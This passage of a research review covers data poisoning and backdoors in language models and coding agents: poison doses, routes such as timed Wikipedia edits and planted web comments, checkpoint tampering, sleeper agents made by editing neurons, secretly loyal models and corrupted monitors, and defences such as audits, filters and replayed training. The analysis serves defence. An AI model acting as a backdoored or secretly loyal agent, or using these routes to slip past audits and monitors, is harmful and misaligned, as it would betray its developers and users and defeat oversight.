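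The researchers also tried two styles of poisoned document with the same triggers and command. The table and the other figures come from the stronger style. The weaker style left the 4-billion-parameter agent with 3.2% success on the ordinary trigger and 0.0% on the rare one. As in Zhan's experiments, whether the backdoor survived depended on a choice by the attacker that had nothing to do with timing.

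### How much poison each study used

These studies report doses in documents, tokens or percentages, and the choice of unit can be misleading. The table converts the pretraining doses to tokens.

| Study | Behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | About 420,000 (250 documents) | 0.00016% in the largest model | Worked after pretraining |
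| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million | 0.001% | Worked after preference training |
| *Train Once, Answer All* | Gibberish | 21 million | 0.01% | Worked after pretraining |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeating the prompt | 100 million | 0.1% | Worked after preference training |
| *Train Once, Answer All* | Repeating the prompt | 210 million | 0.1% | Worked after pretraining |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command, rare trigger | 500,000 (2,500 documents) | 0.0005% | 1.4% after reinforcement learning, any of 32 tries |
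| Hu and colleagues | Running a command, rare trigger | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% after reinforcement learning, any of 32 tries |

Hu's smallest successful dose had ten times as many documents as Souly's but only slightly more tokens, because its documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly's nearly 1,700. When Hu and colleagues used 250 of their shorter documents, the agent backdoor failed at all three model sizes.

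The results for gibberish agree quite well. Zhang and colleagues also tried about 100,000 tokens and saw no clear effect. Souly's 420,000 tokens lie between that dose and the million that worked. The agreement is only approximate, because Souly and colleagues tested before post-training and Zhang and colleagues tested after it.

At similar doses, a backdoor's success depended heavily on the behaviour it was meant to trigger. Around half a million poisoned tokens were enough to make a model reliably produce gibberish, but made an agent run the attacker's command in only 0.07% of single tries. The safety training that followed also differed. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated their language-switch backdoor with fine-tuning that targeted the exact behaviour, whereas the clean data in Hu's experiments did not target the attacker's command.

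Backdoors inserted after pretraining often need fewer examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Zhang and colleagues failed to produce a lasting jailbreak with 100 million poisoned tokens in pretraining. The comparison suggests that late poison is more effective, but the studies also differed in their models, examples and subsequent training, and the 90-example result was measured before any further training.

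### Whether pretraining poison prepares a later attack

So far, pretraining and post-training have appeared as alternative places for the same attack. In February 2026, an argument about secretly loyal models, which would covertly serve the interests of one person or organisation, combined the two. It has four steps:

1. Pretraining mainly gives a model knowledge. Reading about loyal agents doesn't make it one.
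2. Poisoned post-training data has to teach the model whom to serve, what that person wants and how to act on it. If the model already knows most of this from pretraining, the later examples have less to teach.
3. An attacker could therefore use fewer examples and make them less explicit, so that a filter checking each one separately would find nothing wrong.
4. Developers often build their safety monitors from the same pretrained model, so the same preparation might make those monitors easier to corrupt.

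This is a conjecture. No experiment has yet compared how much post-training poison an attacker needs with and without the preparation, but several results are relevant to parts of the conjecture.

Hu's experiments support the idea that poison can lie dormant until later training makes it usable. Many of the models learned the link between trigger and command during pretraining but acted on it only after fine-tuning. That fine-tuning was clean, so the pretraining poison worked without any further poisoning. The experiments leave open whether a pretraining dose too weak to work alone would have made poisoned fine-tuning easier.

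Better evidence that earlier training speeds up relearning comes from harmless data. Plantinga's speech-recognition models seemed to have forgotten German completely, yet they relearned it in 14% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it. Early poisoning could similarly reduce the training a later attacker needs. But 14% is a modest reduction, and those models first trained only on German, whereas poisoned documents would be a tiny part of pretraining.

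Experiments on general attitudes have given mixed results. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models further on harmless programming and multiple-choice data to see whether post-training had only hidden earlier tendencies. The models mostly kept the level of harmful choices they had at the end of post-training, which is some evidence that pretraining text can have a stable influence. But the model trained on text about harmful AI throughout pretraining ended up less harmful than the one trained without it, perhaps because learning about bad behaviour made it easier for clean post-training to correct that behaviour. Testing the conjecture would require checking whether such learning also makes it easier for poisoned post-training to encourage bad behaviour.

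For simple backdoors, an attacker with access to the fine-tuning data may also gain little by getting documents into the pretraining corpus months earlier, if 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples are enough for a jailbreak. This preparation would be more valuable for complicated behaviour, or where the main difficulty is hiding the examples from a reviewer. For well-known people and organisations, it might not require poison, because models already learn a great deal about them from ordinary text. The last step of the argument has the least support, since nobody has shown that a weakness planted in a pretrained model carries over to monitors built from it.

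The central claim would be fairly easy to test on a small scale. An experimenter could pretrain one model on clean data, a second with added documents that prepare the attack, and a third with the same amount of harmless text on the same subjects. Each would then receive several different doses of the same post-training poison. Suppose the prepared model needed 30 examples to reach 90% success and the other two needed 90. The attacker would then need 60 fewer examples because of the preparation, and familiarity with the subject could not explain the difference. If the model with harmless text also needed only 30, the reduction would come from ordinary knowledge, which no filter for poison would remove. The experimenter could also measure how many of the examples a reviewer catches, since preparation might let an attacker use more innocent-looking examples without reducing the number needed.

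## Where poison can enter real training data, phase by phase

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers controlled the training data and could place the poison anywhere in it. An outsider has to publish something and hope that a developer collects it and that it passes the filters. The chance of success differs between phases. Outsiders also rarely control when in training a model sees their text, so even if models have a vulnerable period, many attackers could not target it.

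### Wikipedia and the date of a snapshot

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether someone with little money and no inside access could get bad data into widely used training sets. Some of these sets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content themselves. Others are snapshots, copies of a site that a curator makes on a particular date and distributes unchanged.

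Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. However, Wikipedia also distributes snapshots of its articles, and English Wikipedia copied articles for them twice a month on a predictable schedule. An edit made shortly before an article was copied could therefore enter the snapshot before anyone removed it. Using 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. Across the other language versions they analysed, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

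They made no edits themselves, and their estimate doesn't account for the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who changed thousands of articles in a day. But an attacker may need to change far fewer articles. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. That is roughly 6.5 million articles. If a simple backdoor needs only 250 documents, as it did in earlier work, an attacker would have to change one article in 26,000.

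The date of the snapshot therefore matters as well as the training step. Suppose someone plants an edit just before the 1 June snapshot and a volunteer removes it the next morning. A developer who uses that snapshot a year later will still train on the edit, possibly at any step of the run, but the 20 June snapshot won't contain it. An auditor has to inspect the stored copy, because the edit is no longer in the live article.

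Lists of web addresses have a different weakness, because the content at those addresses can change after the curator checks it. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and replace what the site shows. Carlini and colleagues found that 6.5% of the images in a face dataset from 2010 were on expired domains, compared with 0.3% in a much larger dataset from 2022. For less than $60 a year, they could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets they studied. They also simulated an attack on a private copy of one dataset by replacing 1,000 of its 400 million images. The model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

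This second route matters less for language models because their pretraining text comes mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a stored page doesn't change when its domain is sold. A new owner could still change the pages before the next crawl.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence for each weakness. The curator of an address list can publish a digital fingerprint of every file so that users can discard any file that has changed. The maintainers of six datasets now do this, but the check also discards files with harmless changes. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. For Wikipedia, holding each snapshot back for a day to include moderators' corrections would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth. A delay would not help Common Crawl, which has no moderators to make corrections.

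### How much planted text survives the filters

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined the open web more broadly, using comments that members of the public post under articles and blog entries. Its measure, HalfLife, estimates the chance that text planted this way ends up in a training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(crawler's text contains it) × P(filters keep the page).

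The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages. When they converted these pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived. Finally, they ran these pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, which kept 5.5%. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

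An attacker would need to successfully post roughly 6,300 comments on crawled pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, since about 4% of those comments would survive. The 0.13% rate would put the number at about 190,000 pages tried, but that rate covers all crawled pages, and most of the losses come from pages with no comment section, which an attacker would skip.

That number is probably too low, because the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. Souly's 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, as many as about 8,400 such comments. At a 4% survival rate, an attacker would have to post about 210,000 comments for that many to survive. No experiment has yet shown whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more here, so the number of comments needed is uncertain by a factor of more than 30.

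Advertisements turned out not to work as a route for poison. They put an outsider's words on other people's pages, but they load separately and don't appear in the text that the crawler saves. An auditor who ranked sources by how easily strangers can buy space on them would have wasted effort on adverts.

Whether poison survives also depends on its type. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training. In tests, rewriting removed gibberish and instructions to repeat a prompt, but about two-thirds of the planted claims that favoured one company over another kept their meaning. However, text that blends in may have less lasting influence. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, planted comments without question-and-answer labels raised the preference for the attacker's choice by 18.2 percentage points after pretraining, but clean fine-tuning erased the effect. Comments laid out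 as a conversation with an assistant, which a filter could spot more easily, still had an effect of 2.6 points after fine-tuning.

These are estimates from simulations with one set of filters. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, and some sites with visible comment sections block automated posts. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter differently. Of the three figures, the 5.5% is probably the least applicable to other developers, because it depends entirely on choices that each developer makes in private.

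### Triggers in a run of trillions of tokens

HalfLife estimates how much poison would get in, but not whether a few scattered documents still have an effect in a training run of realistic length. *Gaperon* provides some evidence on this. A team at the French research institute Inria trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They spread 25,600 documents with a trigger for switching from English to French through the training data, along with another 25,600 with a different trigger for German. Each document appeared in training once.

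The team then tested the finished models on 1,000 new documents, apparently with one try for each.

| Model | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion parameters | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The smallest Gaperon model trained on more than 1,300 tokens per parameter, compared with at most about 40 in Souly's experiments. Its developers also changed the data mix during training, as commercial developers do, gradually increasing the share of higher-quality text. The backdoors still worked, so a long and fairly ordinary training run does not by itself remove the effect of scattered poison.

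The Gaperon models don't show how little poison would be enough at this scale. Each trigger had about a hundred times as many documents as Souly's 250, with one every 80 to 160 million tokens, compared with one every billion or so in Souly's largest model. If the number of documents needed starts to rise in very long runs, as Chang's estimates for invented facts suggested it might, Gaperon used too many to reveal it. The results are also not fully independent of Souly's, because the UK AI Security Institute supplied the trigger data in a collaboration that included Souly.

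Because the models are public, other researchers can study their internals without paying for a training run. *LLM Forensics* (2026) searched the two smaller models for internal features that respond to the triggers, then tested those features by suppressing or amplifying them. Features for the German trigger were easier to detect than to use for steering the output, probably because the models had seen much less German than French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the parts of the models that respond to the triggers with the parts that handle natural language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Its German results are consistent with the view that such a trigger relies on the model already knowing the target language.

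Small experiments that start from late checkpoints can't test this view because the model already knows the language. Gaperon's developers planned to release hundreds of intermediate checkpoints. Researchers could use them to find when each trigger began to work and compare that with the model's progress in French and German. The developers also planted 130 invented facts based on Chang's, so researchers could also use the same checkpoints to study how a model remembers facts over trillions of tokens.

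Since the poison was spread through the whole run, Gaperon can't directly show whether early or late documents mattered more. To find out, someone would have to resume training from several checkpoints with a new trigger. But spreading the poison out makes the test realistic, because an outsider's documents would be scattered in much the same way.

### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

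Many companies skip pretraining. They download a model that someone else has trained, fine-tune it on a public dataset and deploy it, so they have to trust the publishers of both the model and the dataset.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's account of attacks on this supply chain, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. This is more serious than a chatbot producing gibberish, because a coding agent runs commands on its user's computer and a backdoor could give an outsider access to the company's systems.

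The amount of data can be very small. *Kerkoporta* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor in models that power coding agents, the programs that let a model work on a user's files, and tests it with Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The first stage of training used roughly 15,000 coding tasks, and the second used reinforcement learning on only 100 to 200. A person could read all 200 of those tasks, but could not read even a thousandth of a pretraining corpus. However, a company that downloaded only the finished checkpoint would not have the tasks to read.

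A checkpoint can also contain a backdoor that did not come from training data, so no data audit would find it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. It also reports that advanced AI agents could detect the unusual edits by examining the model's parameters. For a company that starts from someone else's model, checking the downloaded file may therefore be as important as checking its fine-tuning data.

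### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

Everything so far in this section is a demonstration, a simulation or an estimate. To confirm a real case of data poisoning, someone would have to find the harmful examples, establish that they were planted deliberately and show that they changed a model. This is difficult when the training data is private and a backdoor leaves ordinary test scores unchanged, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

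Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of an attack by searching two image datasets for web domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In the smaller dataset, among domains with more than ten images, they found one match, owned by a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from the larger dataset, LAION-400M. In 2023 they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Their search covered only one method of attack on images, so it doesn't rule out attacks on text, or on any dataset since.

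The more recent evidence concerns other kinds of tampering. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the neuron-editing technique outside research. But a real attack on AI software occurred in the same month. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained a program that stole login credentials for cloud services.

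The malicious code ran whenever Python started and didn't depend on a model learning anything, so this was not data poisoning. It shows that attackers are already interested in the supply chain around AI agents. It may also suggest why data poisoning is less attractive to ordinary criminals. They can get credentials within minutes from a poisoned package, but might wait a year for a poisoned web page to affect a model, if it ever does.

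### Why outsiders rarely choose the training step

Developers usually collect and filter their pretraining data, mix the sources and shuffle the documents before training begins. After shuffling, a page's publication date doesn't affect when the model trains on it, so a page from ten years ago is as likely to appear in the first batch as one from last month.

If the order is fully random and n poisoned documents survive the filters, the average number that fall within a given part of the run is

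n × f,

where f is that part's share of the run. With 250 documents, only 2.5 on average would fall within the first 1% of training. To get 250 into that first 1%, an attacker would need about 25,000 in the whole corpus. The other 24,750 would be spread over the rest of the run, where they would probably plant the backdoor anyway. For an outsider, a short critical period at the start of pretraining would therefore be of little practical use.

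Shuffling also affects which experiments resemble a realistic attack. Souly's timing tests filled whole batches with poison at a chosen checkpoint, which only someone who controls the training run could do. The models trained with poison at random positions, including Gaperon, are much closer to what an outsider could achieve.

Midtraining is probably the most important exception for language models. Documents are still shuffled within this phase, but developers choose its sources separately. If a developer reserves a public collection for midtraining, anyone who can add to that collection can place text near the end of the model's next-token training without knowing the exact step.

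Stricter filters should make this harder, but they can make some kinds of text more common in the data. Gaperon's developers hid 35 questions from three well-known tests among nearly 100,000 web documents and ranked everything with four quality filters. One filter, used to build the data for an earlier Olmo model, put every question from two of the tests in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, those questions would become about 20 times as common in the data. Leaked test questions aren't poison, and nobody has shown that filters would favor text carrying a backdoor in the same way. Still, a developer can't assume that the most heavily filtered data is the safest.

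Continual updates also give outsiders some control over when their text enters training. If a company retrains its model every month on new web pages or conversations, a text's publication date largely determines which update includes it. An attacker could wait until a product became popular, or repeat the attack after each update, much as a malicious participant can in federated learning.

People who publish fine-tuning data can choose the phase it enters, because a set of prompts and answers is mainly useful for post-training. These sets are small, so a few bad examples make up a larger share of the data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to manipulate a model through a trigger phrase. Developers also increasingly fine-tune agents on recordings of stronger agents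 using live websites, and the owners of those websites decide what the agents see. This makes Hu and colleagues' assumption that companies keep outsiders away from post-training data less true for agents.

Insiders have the most control over when a model sees poisoned data. An employee who can change the order of the data could put poison in any batch, including the early batches that outsiders can barely target. Carlini and colleagues assumed that everyone who maintains and distributes a dataset is honest, so their low estimates of what an attack would cost don't cover this risk. An insider might also have easier options, such as replacing a checkpoint.

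The table gives data volumes from the Olmo 3 and K2 recipes and, for the smallest sets, from *Kerkoporta*. Insiders can reach every phase.

| Phase | Outsiders who can reach it | Amount of data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Anyone who can edit or comment on public web pages | 6 to 22 trillion tokens | Estimates by Carlini and colleagues and HalfLife; triggers that worked in *Gaperon* |
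| Midtraining | Contributors to the selected sources | 100 billion to 1.9 trillion tokens | Indirect, from tests of quality filters in *Gaperon* |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dataset publishers, contractors, owners of websites that agents visit | About 15,000 tasks to 2.3 million examples | Demonstrations by Minnich and colleagues and in *Kerkoporta* |
| Reinforcement learning | Publishers of tasks and test environments | 100 to 105,000 tasks or prompts | Demonstration in *Kerkoporta* |
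| Downloaded checkpoint | Whoever publishes or alters the file | No further data needed | Demonstrations by Minnich and colleagues and Microsoft |

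## Where to spend a data-auditing budget

A developer with a fixed auditing budget can't check every phase thoroughly, so money spent on one phase leaves less for the others. For each phase, the expected harm from poison is roughly

e × (1 − d) × s × h,

where e is the chance that poison enters, d the chance that an audit finds and removes it, s the chance that its effect survives to deployment, and h the harm if it does. Spending more on a phase raises d. The next dollar should go wherever it reduces the total most, which depends on e × s × h and on how much d rises per dollar.

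The most dangerous phase can therefore be a poor place to spend money. Suppose that, without an audit, pretraining poison would cause 10 units of expected harm and fine-tuning poison would cause 2. If $10,000 buys either a 1% chance of catching the pretraining poison or a 50% chance of catching the fine-tuning poison, auditing pretraining prevents 0.1 units of expected harm and auditing fine-tuning prevents 1 unit.

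The experiments on timing mostly help estimate s. Developers have to estimate e and h from what they know about their suppliers and users, but they can calculate the cost of raising d fairly well, at least for the simplest kind of audit.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose a dataset of N documents contains k poisoned ones, and a reviewer reads n documents chosen at random. The chance of missing all the poison is about

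(1 − n/N)^k.

To have a 95% chance of reading at least one poisoned document, a reviewer must read n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)) documents, where N is the number of documents in the dataset and k is the number that are poisoned. For the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed, that is about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size. The table is based on a reviewer who recognises poison on sight and takes one minute to read each document.

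| Phase | Documents or examples | Random sample needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 260 million | 3.1 million | 52,000 hours |
| Midtraining | 100 million | 1.2 million | 20,000 hours |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 million | 12,000 | 200 hours |

The pretraining figure is based on Souly's largest run, which used 260 billion tokens, at about 1,000 tokens per document. That run is small by current standards. The sample would be about 116 million documents for Olmo 3, which had 9.7 billion web documents after filtering, and reading it would take roughly a thousand years of full-time work.

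Assuming 250 poisoned examples in every phase makes fine-tuning look easier to audit than it is, because attackers may need fewer there. In one experiment, 90 poisoned examples were enough for a jailbreak, and finding one of those 90 among a million examples takes a sample of 33,000. If the attacker uses only 20, the sample rises to 139,000, which takes about 2,300 hours to review. That is far less than pretraining requires, but more than a year of work for one person.

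The assumption that a reviewer always recognises poison matters even more. A reviewer can easily spot a page that breaks into gibberish, but may miss one bad command in a plausible set of installation instructions. If the reviewer recognises one poisoned document in ten, every sample has to be about ten times as large to give the same chance of finding one. If the reviewer recognises one in a hundred, reading the whole dataset gives only a 92% chance of noticing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

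### Finding one poisoned document and removing the rest

A 1.2% sample contains about three of the 250 poisoned documents on average, so removing only those leaves about 247. Souly's attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. To reduce the count to 100 by reading alone, a reviewer would have to read about 60% of the corpus, or 156 million documents.

The sample is mainly useful for detecting that the corpus contains poison. Once a reviewer has found one poisoned document, a program can search the whole corpus for the same unusual phrase, or for other documents from the same website or contributor. This takes very little work compared with reading and could remove nearly all the poison if the attacker used one fixed trigger. It works less well if the trigger is a general pattern, like the file paths in Hu's experiments, or if the documents came from many unrelated accounts. Souly and colleagues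 also cite an attack that taught a model responses to prompts that never appeared in its training corpus, so a search for those prompts would find nothing.

Finding no poison in a sample does not rule out a successful attack. If a perfect reviewer reads 12,000 of a million fine-tuning examples and finds no poison, the developer can be 95% confident that the dataset contains fewer than about 250 poisoned examples. It could still contain the 90 that were enough for a jailbreak.

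### How automated filters change the costs

A filter can check every document, so its error rates matter more than the size of the dataset. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses the true positive rate (the share of poisoned examples flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of clean examples flagged by mistake).

A filter that flags 90% of poison and 1% of clean data would flag 225 poisoned examples and about 10,000 clean ones in the fine-tuning dataset, which one person could read in about a month. In the pretraining corpus, it would also flag 225 poisoned documents, but with 2.6 million clean ones. That is too many to read, but the developer could discard everything flagged, losing 1% of the corpus and leaving 25 poisoned documents. The main drawbacks of a pretraining audit would then be the computing it requires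 and the data it discards, rather than the time spent reading.

An attacker could still get 250 documents past the filter by planting 2,500, but an attack ten times as large is more likely to show up in a random sample.

Real filters may do much worse than this imaginary one. Many work by training a model on the suspect data and looking for examples that it processes differently, such as those that form a separate cluster in its internal activations. Qi and colleagues point out that these differences can be faint when there is little poison, and that attackers can design examples to hide them.

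Qi and colleagues propose a method called confusion training, which makes poisoned examples easier to tell from clean ones. It needs a small set of trusted examples, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. The defender assigns random labels to the trusted examples and trains a model on them together with the suspect data, weighting the trusted examples heavily. The random labels stop the model from learning what a normal cat or ship looks like, but it can still learn the link between a trigger and the attacker's label. If the model's prediction for a suspect example still matches the label in the dataset, that example is probably poisoned. The method was tested on image and malware classifiers against 14 attacks, and it outperformed 14 other defences. Ordinary web text has no labels to randomise, so the method doesn't transfer directly to pretraining.

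Adding more poisoned examples makes an attack easier to detect, but more of them can also remain after filtering. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 attacks and 32 defences on image classifiers. Under most of the defences that filter out suspicious examples, attacks became more successful as the share of poisoned data rose from 0.1% to 10%, probably because the filters missed more poisoned examples.

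### Concentrating the audit or spreading it

The strongest argument for concentrating on late data is that there is much less of it to read. If each dataset contains 250 poisoned items, a random fine-tuning example is 260 times as likely to be poisoned as a random pretraining document. The first hour of reading should therefore go to pretraining data only if undetected poison there has at least 260 times the expected harm (e × s × h) of undetected poison in fine-tuning data. Data also affects the finished model more at some points in training than at others, which could justify extra checks on the data used at those points.

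The advantage of auditing fine-tuning data shrinks as the audit proceeds. After auditors read 12,000 fine-tuning examples, the chance that they have missed all the poison is only 5%, so further reading prevents about a twentieth as much harm as it did at the start. Pretraining poison then needs to be only 13 times as harmful as fine-tuning poison for the next hour to be better spent on pretraining data. Pretraining poison still matters because some pretraining backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

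Attackers who know that a developer audits only the fine-tuning data have a reason to poison the pretraining data instead. A simple game shows how this changes the best plan. The developer audits either pretraining or fine-tuning data, and the attacker poisons one of them without knowing which the developer chose. Suppose successful poisoning causes an expected harm of 40 in pretraining and 60 in fine-tuning, and an audit catches 30% of pretraining attacks and 90% of fine-tuning attacks. The table shows the expected harm for each combination.

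| | Attacker poisons pretraining | Attacker poisons fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Developer audits pretraining | 28 | 60 |
| Developer audits fine-tuning | 40 | 6 |

If the developer always audits fine-tuning, the attacker poisons pretraining and the expected harm is 40. If the developer always audits pretraining, the attacker poisons fine-tuning and the expected harm is 60. If the developer audits pretraining with probability q and fine-tuning otherwise, poisoning pretraining causes an expected harm of 40 − 12q, and poisoning fine-tuning causes 6 + 54q. The two are equal when q is about 0.52, which makes the expected harm about 33.8 whichever phase the attacker chooses.

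The developer does best by auditing pretraining slightly more than half the time, even though pretraining audits are much less effective than fine-tuning audits. Fine-tuning audits are effective enough that a 48% chance of one deters the attacker from relying on that phase.

Randomizing which phase to audit is best when the attacker would rather poison either phase unaudited than the other phase audited. If poisoning pretraining caused an expected harm of only 5, the attacker would choose fine-tuning even if it were sure to be audited, because the harm there would still be 6. The developer should then audit fine-tuning every time. Auditing only one phase is therefore right when that phase is much more dangerous even after an audit, but not simply because it is cheaper to check.

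A developer can often split the budget between training phases instead of choosing one at random. If there are 250 poisoned examples, reading 6,000 fine-tuning examples gives a 78% chance of finding at least one, while tossing a coin to decide whether to read 12,000 or none gives a 47.5% chance. Splitting also works when the attacker can see the plan, whereas a random choice has to stay secret until the attacker can no longer switch phases. Random choice makes more sense for checks that are useless on half the budget, such as a detailed investigation of one supplier.

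In the larger pretraining corpus, though, reading another 6,000 documents would give only a 0.6% chance of finding poison. A sensible budget would therefore fund automated filters for pretraining and human readers for fine-tuning.

The attacker in the game has more freedom than most outsiders, who rarely control which training phase their documents end up in. Against attackers who can't choose a phase or react to the audits, the developer can ignore the game and spend each dollar where it prevents the most harm. The game applies better to contractors, dataset publishers and employees.

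### Looking for examples that a model learns too fast

Some defences look for poisoned data by tracking when the model learns each example. In an image classifier, the poisoned images may all carry the same trigger and the same label. Linking that trigger to that label is much simpler than learning to recognise a cat, so the model often learns the link first, and its error on the poisoned images falls unusually quickly.

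Anti-Backdoor Learning, one of the defences that Wu and colleagues tested, isolates the examples with the lowest error early in training, because these are more likely to be poisoned. Later in training, it makes the model unlearn them. The method doesn't need to find every poisoned example, because a few hundred may be enough to weaken the rule they share.

Wu and colleagues confirmed that models learn most poison quickly, and faster when there is more of it or the trigger is stronger. They also found that poisoned images produced larger gradients than clean images did, and that these gradients were more closely aligned with each other because they all pushed the model towards the same label. But when only 0.1% of the images were poisoned, their combined gradient was too weak to dominate training.

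BadNets, an attack that adds a small patch to each poisoned image, was an exception. The model sometimes learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones, yet the finished backdoor worked very well. A defender who looked only for fast learning would have missed it. Wu and colleagues think the learning was slower because the random changes made to images during training, a standard way to improve accuracy, often disrupted the patch.

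The amount of poison can also determine whether the defence works at all. Against an attack that leaves the labels correct, Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated 500 images from CIFAR-10. All 500 were poisoned when 10% of the training images were poisoned, but none were when the rate was 5%, or about 2,500 images, so the later unlearning step could not weaken the backdoor.

These rates are thousands of times higher than those in Souly's pretraining experiments. Pretraining also uses most documents only once or a few times, so there is no long record of how fast the model learned each one. A filter that looks for low error would also miss gibberish poison, because the model's error on random tokens would stay high even after it had learned to produce them. The idea seems more promising for fine-tuning, where developers often repeat a small dataset and poisoned answers may resemble each other.

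### Replaying segments of training

Checking the data doesn't help if someone changes it during training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a client who pays a cloud company to train a model. A dishonest company could use different data or alter the training procedure, then return a model with a backdoor.

Their defence repeats parts of the training elsewhere:

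1. The client divides the run into short segments and saves the model after each one.
2. For some randomly chosen segments, the client sends the starting model, data and instructions to several other companies as well.
3. Each company trains for the same number of steps and returns its model.
4. The client measures how differently the returned models behave. Honest copies should be very similar, while a model with a backdoor should stand apart.

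If a run has T steps and the client checks m segments of k steps each, the chance of checking a single altered step is

m × k / T.

Repeating a fifth of the run therefore gives a 20% chance of checking that step. An attacker who has to reinforce the backdoor in several segments is more likely to be caught. If the client uses n companies, the check adds m × k × (n − 1) training steps. The main statistical test needed about six honest companies to be more than 95% accurate. With eight companies, checking a fifth of the run would add as many training steps as 1.4 full runs, which is practical for a small classifier but hardly for a large language model.

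Jia and colleagues tested the method in 15 settings, each with eight honest servers and eight that inserted different backdoors. It classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly. Its one mistake was flagging an honest server in an early stage of training.

Early training is harder to check by replay because the model is still changing quickly, and small differences between batches can make honestly trained copies diverge. When the learning rate was raised tenfold, honestly trained models also differed so much that replay no longer identified them reliably. Jia and colleagues regard the early weakness as minor because later training would probably erase a backdoor inserted only at the start, which they confirmed for one small image classifier. If some early poison does last, as research on critical periods might suggest, replay would be least reliable when it was most needed. The high learning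 rates at the start of midtraining might also make replay less reliable, though nobody has tested this.

Replay can't detect poison that was already in the agreed dataset, because every honest company would train on the same bad documents and return similar models. The method is aimed at people who control training, including insiders who could place poison in a chosen batch. It might also catch an attack that uses no poisoned data. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier attack that planted a backdoor just by changing the order of clean examples, and they expect such an order to produce unusual updates.

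So far, the method works only for classifiers. Besides image classifiers, Jia and colleagues tried it on a language model that sorts news articles by topic, and the method classified all five servers correctly. But their preferred measure of behaviour compares the labels that models assign, and they know of no suitable equivalent for models that generate text.

### Testing each checkpoint and putting clean data last

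Developers can also test a saved checkpoint after every training phase. One clean result isn't enough, because some backdoors show clearly only after later training. Repeating all the earlier tests after each phase takes little compute compared with training, but the tests can only find triggers that someone thought to try.

Saved checkpoints become more useful once an auditor has a suspected trigger. If the finished model and the checkpoint after midtraining respond to it, but the checkpoint after pretraining does not, the auditor could start with the midtraining data. To reduce the risk of missing a backdoor hidden in the pretraining checkpoint, the auditor could first give a copy of each checkpoint the same short round of fine-tuning on clean data. If the pretraining copy then responds to the trigger, the search should move to the pretraining data.

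Putting the best-checked data last, as the experiments on forgetting suggested, should let clean training weaken any earlier backdoor, but how much it weakens varies widely. Wu and colleagues found one reason by fine-tuning poisoned image classifiers on a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. In one attack, a model trained with 10% poison classified 92% of the clean set correctly before fine-tuning, and its internal activations then changed a lot. A model trained with 5% poison already classified 99% correctly, so its activations changed much less and it kept more of its backdoor.

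Clean data that teaches a model something new should weaken a backdoor more than clean data it already predicts well, though nobody has shown that this reliably removes pretraining backdoors. Training on trusted data last also makes that data a more valuable target. If an attacker poisons it, no later clean training will weaken the effect, so this plan depends on a thorough audit of the last phase.

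### Official guidance and developers' disclosures

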